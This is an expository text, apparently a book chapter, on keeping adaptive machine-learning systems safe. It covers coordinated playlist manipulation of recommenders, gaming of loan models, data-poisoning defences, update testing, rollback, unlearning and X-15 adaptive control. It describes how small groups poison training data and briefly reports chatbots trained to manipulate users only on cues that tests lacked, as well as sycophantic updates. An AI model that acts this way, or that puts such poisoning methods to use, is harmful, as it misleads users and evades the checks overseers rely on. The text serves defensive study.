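Fans who want to promote a song have a harder task because they must change what other people see. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested this on a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. They trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists, after each member of a simulated group had added one new song to one playlist. They measured amplification, the share of other playlists for which the model recommended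 the song divided by the group's share of all playlists.

| Group's share of playlists | Amplification, random position | Amplification, chosen position | Other playlists that got the song (chosen position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The new song's position in a playlist matters because the model learns which songs follow which. Nearly half the songs in the data appear in only one playlist. If a member puts the new song right after one of these, that playlist may be most of the model's evidence about what comes next. Members need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from play counts on Spotify's website. Using those counts, a group of 1% got over 85% of the amplification it would have got with full knowledge.

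The last column multiplies the group's share by the amplification to show the song's overall reach. Two hundred fans had a large effect for their number, but 99.5% of other playlists still didn't get the song. A group with 2% of all playlists, using a different placement, reached about 20%. Side effects were small. Even for groups above 3%, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced one that the listener would have found relevant, and the losses weren't concentrated on any particular artist. The experiment covers only one round of training and doesn't show whether the song would go on to spread through the feedback loop or whether the company would respond.

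Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish their method from attacks with fake profiles, because the members are real users who barely alter their own playlists. They also admit that a star's fans, or one person who controls many playlists, could use it just as well. If everyone used it, the advantage might cancel out.

Several groups may also act at once without a common plan. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that a group's success depends partly on how far its signal conflicts with the other data. In the simple case above, two groups that attached different labels to the same word would work against each other, and the larger would win, but both could succeed if they used different words. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on such groups' influence that each group can compute while knowing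 only part of what the others are doing.

### Fast retraining and faked applications

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) describes a model in which retraining sooner, a company's natural response to discovering gaming, can backfire. The model contains many lenders and many loan applicants, and within each group, a strategy spreads if it earns more than average.

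Moderate lenders accept all applicants who would repay, but can't detect faked applications. Strict lenders reject faked applications, but also reject good applicants who don't pay extra to improve their record. Applicants who would not repay can either fake their data or honestly improve. Faking is cheaper, and neither kind of lender treats it worse than improving, so in the long run these applicants all fake.

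In the end, either strict lenders take over and good applicants bear the extra cost, or moderate lenders take over and the fakers get their loans. In one version, 85% of applicants are good, and lenders gain 20 from a good loan and lose 50 on a bad one. 30% of starting points lead to unchecked faking when lenders and applicants adapt at the same speed, compared with 52% when lenders adapt five times as fast.

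In the equations, the outcome depends on whether lenders or good applicants adapt faster. Once all the bad applicants are faking, moderate lenders earn more than strict ones as long as over 44% of good applicants have not yet paid to improve, because strict lenders turn those people away. Good applicants benefit from paying to improve when more than 10% of lenders are strict. If lenders adapt quickly, they relax their standards before many good applicants have improved, and the rest then have no need to. If lenders adapt slowly, good applicants improve first, and lenders no longer lose business by being strict.

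With unchecked faking, lenders' average profit per applicant is 9.5 instead of 17, but good applicants are better off because they get their loans without the extra expense. "Retraining" in this model only means that lenders copy the more profitable of two thresholds, which is much simpler than updating a neural network. Couto and colleagues also acknowledge a 2021 finding by Zrnic and others that faster updates by a single decision-maker reduced the risk for both sides. They suspect that competition between lenders explains the difference. The model is a good reason not to assume that faster retraining is safer, but it is weak support for slowing retraining down.

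Better detection helped far more than any change in speed. When moderate lenders could recognise fakes, 96% of starting points led to moderate standards and honest improvement, even when only half the applicants were good at the start.

### Protecting the training data

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one account can influence training. If a company counted at most five votes per account on a subject, the attacker with 200 votes would need 40 accounts. A stricter version is differential privacy, a way of training that caps the effect of each person's data and adds random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) models a group that steers a system trained this way by making the average training step point in the direction it wants. A cap reduces each member's effect on that step, but many small effects can still add up. Fans who each change one playlist, for example, are already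 below any reasonable cap. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) likewise warns that an algorithm can be robust to any single user and still be steered by a group, and that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

Per-user caps also discard useful data when a few people supply most of what is available on a subject. For example, a handful of blind users might send most of the reports about how a chatbot's answers work with a screen reader. The company would discard most of those reports but keep all the reports of a common complaint spread across a million accounts. Noise can also hide a pattern that appears in only a few people's data.

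Outlier filtering discards data that look very different from the rest. It should catch crude fake profiles and hundreds of near-identical prompts, but probably not a real playlist with one added song. Honest people with unusual habits are more at risk of being filtered out than careful attackers who imitate ordinary users. If a service with a million users drops the most unusual 1%, it discards the data of 10,000 people. They could include all 5,000 users whose data look odd because they speak a minority language.

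A company can also hold new data for some days before training on it, which gives staff time to notice a sudden raid and delete the resulting data. This would help against the kind of attack that Microsoft described if the harm came through training. A delay does not stop users from making a chatbot repeat a slur immediately, and patient attackers can wait. It also holds back reports from people with new information, such as residents correcting a chatbot's flood advice while the water is rising. New artists and their first listeners would wait longer too, and predictions would be more out of date for everyone.

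Finally, developers can compare incoming data with a reference set of examples that people they trust have checked. They might give less weight to votes that contradict the set, or reject a batch of data that makes the model do worse on it. This works against falsehoods that the set covers, but it would not have caught claims about an invented animal, because the set would have no examples about that animal. Users who disagree with the set are also sometimes right. If it lists a drug's known side effects, the first patients to report a new one will look just like people spreading a false rumour, and someone has to read their reports to tell the difference.

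## Testing each update and undoing bad ones

Some bad data will get past any filter, so a company also has to test each new version and be able to withdraw it. A test result applies only to the version tested. It indicates how that version will behave in real use only if the test cases resemble the requests that users will make, in roughly the same proportions.

### What a clean test result means

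Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 0.1% and $n$ is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three.

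A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 100,000 times. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent. If they are rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which could only show that the failure rate is below about 10%. No number of trials will reveal a failure if they all leave out the situation that triggers it. Williams and colleagues trained manipulative chatbots that public tests mostly missed, because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the manipulation.

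The limit also applies only to the version that the developer tested. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 versions a year, and running 3,000 new trials on each would require more than five million trials. Some bad versions would still pass by luck. If every version had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, about 87 of them would complete their trials without a failure.

Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to change a model's answers to unrelated questions. This weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that old tests still count for something because consecutive versions are so similar, since that argument assumes a limit on how much one update can change.

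### How acceptable losses add up

Tests are noisy, so a company can rarely prove that a new version is at least as good as the old one. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that is right 80% of the time will typically score a point or so above or below its true accuracy. Companies therefore often allow an update to score slightly lower than the version it replaces. If each version may be one point worse than the last, ten updates can lose ten points without breaking the rule.

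Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline in the quality of approved drugs that can happen when they compare each new drug with the latest approved one, which may itself be slightly worse than its predecessor. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem for programs that diagnose disease. It measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

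In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In a third, the developer kept retraining on a growing dataset, which nearly always helped.

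| Approval policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise, then ups and downs: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
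| Error budget that grows after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version let the program lose seven points after about nine updates. Using the original version as a fixed benchmark prevented that loss but didn't protect later gains. In the second simulation, this policy kept accepting any update that compared well with the weak original, even after the program had become much better. It approved about 42 updates, while the error budgets approved two.

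The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 in any stretch of 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved so far, so small losses can't build up unnoticed. Testing a candidate uses up a part of the budget equal to the tests' chance of wrongly approving it, and that part becomes available again once the tests drop out of the 15-round window. The more generous variant adds to the budget whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark.

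The last column shows that this caution can lower sensitivity. When nearly every update was an improvement, approving all of them gave an average sensitivity about ten points higher than using either error budget did.

A more serious limitation for adaptive systems is that the guarantee depends on the better of two models staying better. In another simulation, every proposed model was worse on average but looked better at certain times. Using the error budget gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their error budgets can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. Cursor updates so often that it would go through about 3,500 versions between reviews.

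### Why a test set wears out

If a developer tries 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A change that passed by luck would probably fail a second test on new data, but it would pass again on the same data, and the developer could then build further changes on top of it.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who did this with a test set of 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. The developer changed the model's weight on an irrelevant variable and, whenever a change passed, moved that weight further in the same direction. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When the researchers tested each change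 separately, allowing a 10% chance of error each time, they approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the AUC measured on the test set had risen by at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each change passed, and to divide a fixed error allowance among all the tests that could take place. The developer's next change may depend on every earlier result, so 15 rounds lead to 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% allowance equally leaves about 0.0003% for each, which makes every test very strict. In a simulation where most updates were beneficial, this method approved only two on average. The best method tested approved 5.5 by passing the allowance of each successful test on to later ones and accounting for how similar the versions were. Its final approved model had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75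 under the equal division.

But developers need more than a yes or no to repair a model. They could study one test set in detail and keep a second one sealed for the release decision. The sealed set will stay useful for longer, but it too becomes less reliable with repeated use, and it gets out of date as users' requests change.

### When the model changes the outcomes

After release, staff can test a weather model by comparing its forecasts with what happened, but this doesn't work for a model whose advice changes the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by booking a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the patient's return.

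Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, 40% of whom would return without a follow-up. Doctors book one for 900 of them, which halves their risk. Then 180 of those patients return, along with 40 of the other 100, so the monitor records a return rate of 22%. The model's estimate of 40% looks far too high, although it was correct for patients without a follow-up. If the hospital retrains it on these outcomes without recording who had a follow-up, the model will estimate a 22% risk for such patients. Doctors may then stop booking appointments for them, and more of them will return.

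The error can also make the model look better than it is. Patients who go home without a follow-up are mostly those the model classified as safe, so these classifications look more reliable than they would across all patients, which can hide a real decline. Some predictions bring about the outcome they forecast, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts clinical examples of both kinds. For instance, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, the deaths will seem to confirm its accuracy.

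*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) cites a real example of this distortion, an alert system that led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner. Nobody can know how the patients who got antibiotics would have fared without them. Looking only at untreated patients avoids this problem, but they may differ from the treated ones.

Feng and colleagues compared ways to monitor the readmission model in 12 simulated scenarios in which patients' true risks suddenly changed. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when the risk changed for all patients, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. It was fastest when all patients were affected partly because the figures it tracked had already dropped when doctors began to act on the predictions.

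One correction is to choose some treatments at random, with known probabilities, and weight the outcomes accordingly. Another is to estimate from records how likely each patient was to get a follow-up. This second method requires doctors to sometimes treat similar patients differently, which they are less likely to do the more accurate the model is.

The most sensitive method checked whether the model was overconfident for any group of patients, given the treatment they received. It worked about equally well whether or not treatment was assigned at random. It still assumes that the records include everything that affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome, which the hospital can't verify from those records.

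### Detecting change that the model causes

An ordinary drift detector raises an alarm when incoming data change, but it doesn't show whether the model caused the change. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues propose a detector that tests this by experiment. It divides the range of one input into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. It swaps the blocks' predictions at regular intervals, say every 1,000 cases. If predictions attract more cases of the same kind, a block will fill up while it has one prediction and stop filling up when it has the other. An outside cause is unlikely to start and stop in time with the swaps.

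In tests on artificial data, the detector usually found moderate or strong feedback if the intervals were long enough, and it handled sudden outside changes unless they came more often than the swaps. Its false alarm rate was between 0% and 20%. The researchers consider this promising, but they had set the statistical test to a 1% level, so a rate near 20% would be a problem in practice. A standard detector that looks for rising errors missed the feedback in every test, because a feedback loop can make a model more accurate, as it did in Khritankov's housing market.

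The method's main drawback is that it has to make some wrong predictions on purpose, which a video service might accept but a hospital could not. It also has to act early, because the data stop drifting once the model reaches a stable point. The researchers had no real data with known feedback, so they added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on two of them but failed on the third, a credit card fraud dataset in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent.

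### An update gate, step by step

An update gate can combine these methods to reveal most faults before they affect many people. A cautious company might use five steps.

Testing starts with offline tests, which run before any user sees the new version. They cost little to run and are good at catching known faults that have returned. They miss problems nobody thought to measure, such as sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. They also use recorded or invented requests, so they can't include users' responses to the new version.

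The company then runs the old and new versions on the same cases and looks for new errors that the average score doesn't show. If there are 200, staff can read them all and may find that 150 are in Portuguese. They can also keep a list of cases that no update may break. The comparison misses faults that both versions share, and it can miss gradual change. If each version mentions goblins slightly more often than the last, no single comparison will look alarming, so it helps to include a much older version. With chatbots, nearly every answer will differ in wording, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

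In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers. This can expose crashes, delays and strange answers to requests that the testers didn't anticipate. It doesn't show how users would react to the new version. For example, testing a recommender this way doesn't show whether anyone would have watched its choices, and in a chat, the user's second message is a reply to the old version's first answer.

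Releasing an update to a small share of users is the first step that includes their reactions, but it will miss many rare harms. If 10,000 people use the new version without a serious incident, the rate could still be as high as one in 3,300 by the rule of three, which would mean 30,000 incidents among 100 million users. A short trial also misses slow changes in habits, and faults that people enjoy may improve its results. Another problem arises only in adaptive systems. If 1% of users have the new version, they supply only about 1% of the new training data, so the feedback loop through training stays weak until the full release.

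After that, the company relies on monitoring and on stopping rules, which define what result will halt or reverse an update. Setting these rules in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad sign under pressure to release. The rules also have to allow for repeated checking, because a daily check with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. The monitors that Feng and colleagues tested for the readmission model instead use a running total of shortfalls, with an alarm limit that controls the false alarm rate over the whole period. A small drop that looks like noise on any one day will eventually push the total over the limit if it persists.

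Even a good stopping rule only covers what the company measures, and it may be triggered too late. If harm takes three days to show up, a company on Cursor's schedule will have released 14 more versions by then, and staff will have to work out which update caused it. They can keep a small group of users on an older version for a few weeks to see how the changes have added up. But the older version also becomes less accurate during that time, which makes the newer ones look better than they are.

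### What rollback restores

A rollback puts an earlier version's weights back into service. The company also has to restore the matching instructions and software, since old weights may behave differently with a new system prompt. A rollback can be quick, and GPT-4o's took about a day. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on a European Union website, stresses version control for companies that retrain automatically, so that they can trace changes, check test results and roll back if necessary. It also mentions taking the system offline or filtering its inputs and outputs.

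Restoring the weights doesn't restore the data. Suppose version 7 turns out to be faulty and the company goes back to version 6. If it then trains on the latest data as usual, the next version will be

$$w_{\text{next}} = U(w_6, D_7),$$

where $D_7$ is the data that users produced while version 7 was in service. If version 7 flattered people and they gave it good ratings, those ratings are in $D_7$ and will push the next version towards flattery again. The company can discard $D_7$, but then it loses the useful feedback as well. It also has to know when the trouble began. If staff notice a fault after ten days, there may have been 48 releases since the last good version.

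Retraining from scratch removes whatever earlier updates left in the weights, which is why the European course recommends considering it. But it doesn't help if the cause of the problem is still in the data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that when attackers have planted bad examples and the company has found only some of them, the rest will put the attack back into the new model.

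A rollback also doesn't change models that are already in training. This is why GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI had dealt with the cause. Nor does a rollback undo an update's effects on users. For instance, people who found accounts to follow through X's algorithm would probably still follow them if X withdrew it. The data these users produce afterwards will still reflect the removed version.

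### Removing data from a trained model

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, ideally without training it again. A company might use it after an attack or when a user asks the company to delete their personal data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if the resulting models have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. A common approximate version requires that, for any set $S$ of possible results,

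$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are tolerances. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier with one kind of model than with the other.

Many methods that researchers call unlearning change a model's answers without aiming to remove what it learned. Some train a language model to refuse questions on a subject, make its answers unreliable, or replace one answer with another. These methods may be useful, but a model that refuses every question about a book may still have what it learned from it. Yoon and colleagues point out that such a model can get a perfect score on tests that count only wrong answers and refusals as successes. A model that had never seen the book would score worse because it would sometimes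 guess correctly.

Exact unlearning is possible if the developers plan for it. In a method called SISA, they split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the outputs. To delete data, they retrain only the models that were trained on it. With 20 parts, one request means retraining on 5% of the data, but 20 scattered requests mean retraining about 13 of the 20 models on average. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such methods are generally impractical for models with billions of weights because even partial retraining costs too much.

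*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested a different exact method on models of up to 2.8 billion weights. The system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes during training. To delete examples, it returns to a copy of the model saved before it was first trained on them, then repeats the rest of the training with blanks in their place. After the system deleted a random 5% of the examples, the resulting model matched a separately trained reference model in every bit of all 2,775,208,960 weights.

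This only works if the developers kept those records from the start. The experiments ran on a single graphics processor with fixed software. How much training has to be replayed depends on when the unwanted data came in. A company that has just released a faulty update can remove yesterday's bad batch with a short replay. But if 100 bad examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the first will appear about 1% of the way in on average, so the company will have to repeat nearly all the training.

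Most methods for removing knowledge from large language models are approximate and adjust the weights after training. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether the removed knowledge was really gone. In one experiment, they processed 100 removal requests in a row on a model with 6 billion weights, using training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely. They then briefly retrained the model on the removed text. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on that text and 65.5% on other text.

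| Step size | After unlearning: removed text | After unlearning: other text | After retraining: removed text | After retraining: other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The model recovered fully when the unlearning steps were small, but large steps did lasting damage. Accuracy straight after unlearning was very low in all three cases, so it was a poor predictor of which damage would last. The shift in the model's internal activity was a better predictor, at about 10 and 12 for the two models that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

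Retraining on the removed text makes this a harsh test, since even a model that had never seen the text would learn something from it. But accuracy also recovered on the other text, which the retraining didn't include, rising from 6.2% to 65.0% in one case. The model can't have relearned all of that from scratch, so the weights must still have held much of what unlearning seemed to destroy. Xu and colleagues also report that a tenth of the removed text could be enough to restore performance.

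The researchers found a partial exception with a method that changes only the most influential weights. It cut accuracy on the removed text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on other text also fell by 14 points, and the retraining restored only two of them. The researchers didn't include any of the removed text in this retraining, and they call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

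Ordinary updates to an adaptive system could have the same effect as the retraining in these experiments. Several earlier studies that Xu and colleagues cite found that harmless or unrelated training could bring removed knowledge back, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of such failures. A company that removes knowledge from a system and later trains it on users' chats therefore has to check again that the knowledge is still gone.

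Unlearning is also an unreliable way to clean up after an attack. In *MUBox* (2025), the results varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting, even though the tests assumed the company had already identified all the bad data. One method could no longer maintain the model's general accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the bad examples, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

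Even exact unlearning can't fully undo a bad update in a system that learns from its users. Suppose attackers plant false data in March and the company finds it in June. A model retrained without that data will still learn from what users did in April and May, when they were responding to the corrupted model. The company could discard the data from those months too, but it can't replace it with what users would have produced without the attack.

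## What adaptive flight control shows about guaranteeing a learning system

Tests, rollback and unlearning deal with a new version after training has produced it. Aerospace engineers have spent decades on the more ambitious goal of proving in advance that a controller will behave acceptably however it changes in flight. Their controllers learn from sensors, not users, so they can't change users' tastes or be misled by them. Flight control therefore lets engineers study guarantees separately from the other difficulties of adaptive systems.

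### Why engineers wanted self-adjusting controllers

An autopilot compares how fast the aircraft is turning with how fast the pilot wants it to turn. It multiplies the difference by a number called the gain and moves the control surfaces by the result. A high gain suits thin air, where the surfaces have little effect. In dense air the same gain makes the autopilot overcorrect, and the aircraft starts to oscillate.

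This was a serious problem for the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. It climbed as high as 108 kilometres, and the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost nothing to about nine-tenths of normal sea-level air pressure. Engineers could have chosen a gain in advance for each flight condition, but they would have needed accurate aerodynamic data. NASA fitted one of the three X-15s with the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell controller that adjusted the gain during flight instead. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large.

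According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 adaptive system handled re-entry better than the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft. But its gain often differed from the intended value. Electrical noise or abrupt commands could push it too low. When the aircraft was hardly moving, slack in the control linkage hid the oscillation that the MH-96 relied on, so the gain rose too high and the controls shook once motion resumed. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control in roll because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch commands had used up all their movement.

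### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the X-15 fitted with the MH-96 adaptive flight control system broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was still the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc one minute after launch and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. NASA's managers had not required anyone to test the motor under high-altitude conditions. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported that the automatic damping of pitch and roll had failed. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. Adams later took direct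 control of the small rockets that steer the X-15 in thin air, and seems to have misread an attitude display he had switched to a rarely used mode. Ground controllers had seen signs of trouble but kept telling him he was in good shape.

Nearly four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. He came out of it half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move, and within another 17 seconds the aircraft was breaking up.

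The adaptive controller didn't start the accident, but it probably removed the last chance of recovery. Barshi and colleagues attribute the loads that destroyed the aircraft to this oscillation, which was a known tendency of the MH-96 at high gain. They consider the main causes to be the untested motor and the failure of both the aircraft's design and the ground controllers to warn Adams. They also think the oscillation probably wouldn't have happened if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took direct control, as he was supposed to.

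In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and then with a modern adaptive controller. The aircraft spun and dived in the first simulation and completed its flight in the second. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers, which goes far beyond what the simulation shows. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and they had designed the new controller for that kind of loss. It also used more measurements and had a good fixed controller underneath, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Their longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and examines how the controller and the aircraft together "might have led" to the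 crash.

Their criticism that the MH-96 had no proof of stability is fair, though. Such proofs came later.

### A proof that the error stays bounded

Early adaptive controllers adjusted their settings in whatever direction reduced the error, much as neural network training does. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that engineers soon found this could cause instability, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error. They turned to a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which looks for a quantity, somewhat like energy, that can never increase.

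A one-variable version, close to the one that Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, start from, shows how this works. Let $x$ be the aircraft's rate of turn and $u$ the control input. A dot means rate of change:

$$\dot x = a x + u.$$

The engineers don't know $a$. They want $x$ to follow a well-behaved model, $\dot x_m = a_m x_m + r$, where $r$ is the pilot's command and $a_m$ is negative. The controller uses $u = \theta x + r$, where $\theta$ is the adjustable setting. The ideal setting would be $\theta^* = a_m - a$, which they don't know either. With the tracking error $e = x - x_m$ and a learning speed $\gamma$, the adaptive law is

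$$\dot\theta = -\gamma\, e\, x.$$

Subtracting the model from the aircraft gives the equation for the error, $\dot e = a_m e + (\theta - \theta^*)x$. Now add the squared error to the squared distance of the setting from its ideal value:

$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \frac{(\theta-\theta^*)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

When $V$ is differentiated, the first term contributes $a_m e^2 + (\theta-\theta^*)ex$ and the second contributes $-(\theta-\theta^*)ex$. The unknown parts cancel, leaving

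$$\dot V = a_m e^2 \le 0.$$

Suppose $a = 1$, so that the aircraft is unstable without control, with $a_m = -2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The ideal setting for $\theta$ is then −3. If the controller starts with $\theta = 0$ and no error, $V$ starts at 4.5. Since $V$ can't rise, the error can never exceed 3. Because $V$ falls at a rate of $2e^2$ and can't go below zero, the total squared error over all time is at most 2.25. A lasting error would eventually exceed that total, so the error must shrink to zero if the pilot's commands stay within limits.

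This guarantee is remarkable because it covers every path the learning might take, but it constrains $\theta$ much less than $e$. The contraction argument for retraining showed that different histories lead to the same model, whereas here they can lead to different settings. If the pilot commands nothing and the controller starts with $\theta = 0$, an initial disturbance of $x = 1$ leaves $\theta$ at −2.4, while $x = 3$ leaves it at −4.2. Both settings bring the aircraft back to zero, and then learning stops because there is no error left to learn from.

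For $\theta$ to reach its ideal value, the signals have to vary enough to distinguish right settings from wrong ones, a condition called persistent excitation. Without enough variation, small disturbances can push the setting almost anywhere, rather as the MH-96's gain rose slowly when the aircraft was hardly moving. Annaswamy and Fradkov link persistent excitation to dual control, a 1960 idea in which a controller has to probe the system as well as steer it. Recommenders face the same choice between exploring and showing what already looks best.

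### Stable on paper

The proof above assumes that the equation for $x$ is complete apart from the value of $a$. Real aircraft have actuators that take time to move, structures that bend, and other fast effects that designers leave out. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined how these omitted effects influence controllers that others had proved stable.

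The example is a simple system that responds in about one second, with hidden dynamics that settle about 15 times faster, which an engineer would normally feel safe ignoring. The command was a constant 2, and the disturbance was a wave of size 0.5 at a little over one cycle per second. In the simulation, the output appeared to settle with a small ripple, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system became unstable.

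The one-variable example shows why. Suppose a steady push of size 1 acts on the aircraft and the pilot commands nothing. Feedback reduces the resulting error but can't remove it. Since the target is zero, $e = x$ and the law becomes $\dot\theta = -\gamma x^2$, which is never positive. Any remaining error, whatever its cause, therefore strengthens the feedback. Stronger feedback does no harm in the simple equation, but with the hidden dynamics from Rohrs and colleagues' example added, the aircraft becomes unstable once $\theta$ falls below about −26. At $\gamma = 1$, the drift from −3 to −26 takes about an hour and a half, or about six days if the push is one-tenth as strong.

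Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that a smaller disturbance only delays the instability. They also found that a command or a disturbance at about 2.6 cycles per second was enough to cause instability faster. At that frequency, their controlled system lagged half a cycle behind, so each correction made the error larger.

The earlier proofs are consistent with this, because they assumed that designers knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. But no physical system meets that assumption exactly, and Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical options. When a journal published their 1985 version, the editor added a commentary and noted that the paper had prompted years of discussion.

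### Dead zones, limits and leakage

The repairs mostly change the adaptive law so that it stops learning from errors it can't fix. A dead zone pauses learning while the error is small enough to be noise. A parameter limit, also called projection, stops $\theta$ at a fixed boundary. Leakage keeps pulling $\theta$ back towards a default value. With a default of zero, the law becomes $\dot\theta = -\gamma(ex + \sigma\theta)$, where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the pull.

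The table applies each repair to the one-variable example, with no command from the pilot.

| Adaptive law | Steady push of 1, with hidden dynamics | No push or hidden dynamics, starting from $x = 1$ and $\theta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $\theta$ drifts past −26: unstable | $\theta$ stops at −2.4, no error remains |
| Dead zone for errors below 0.1 | $\theta$ stops at −11 | $\theta$ stops at −2.4, no error remains |
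| Limit at −10 | $\theta$ stops at −10 | $\theta$ stops at −2.4, no error remains |
| Leakage with $\sigma = 0.01$ | $\theta$ settles near −5.3 | $\theta$ settles at −1, an error of 0.1 remains |

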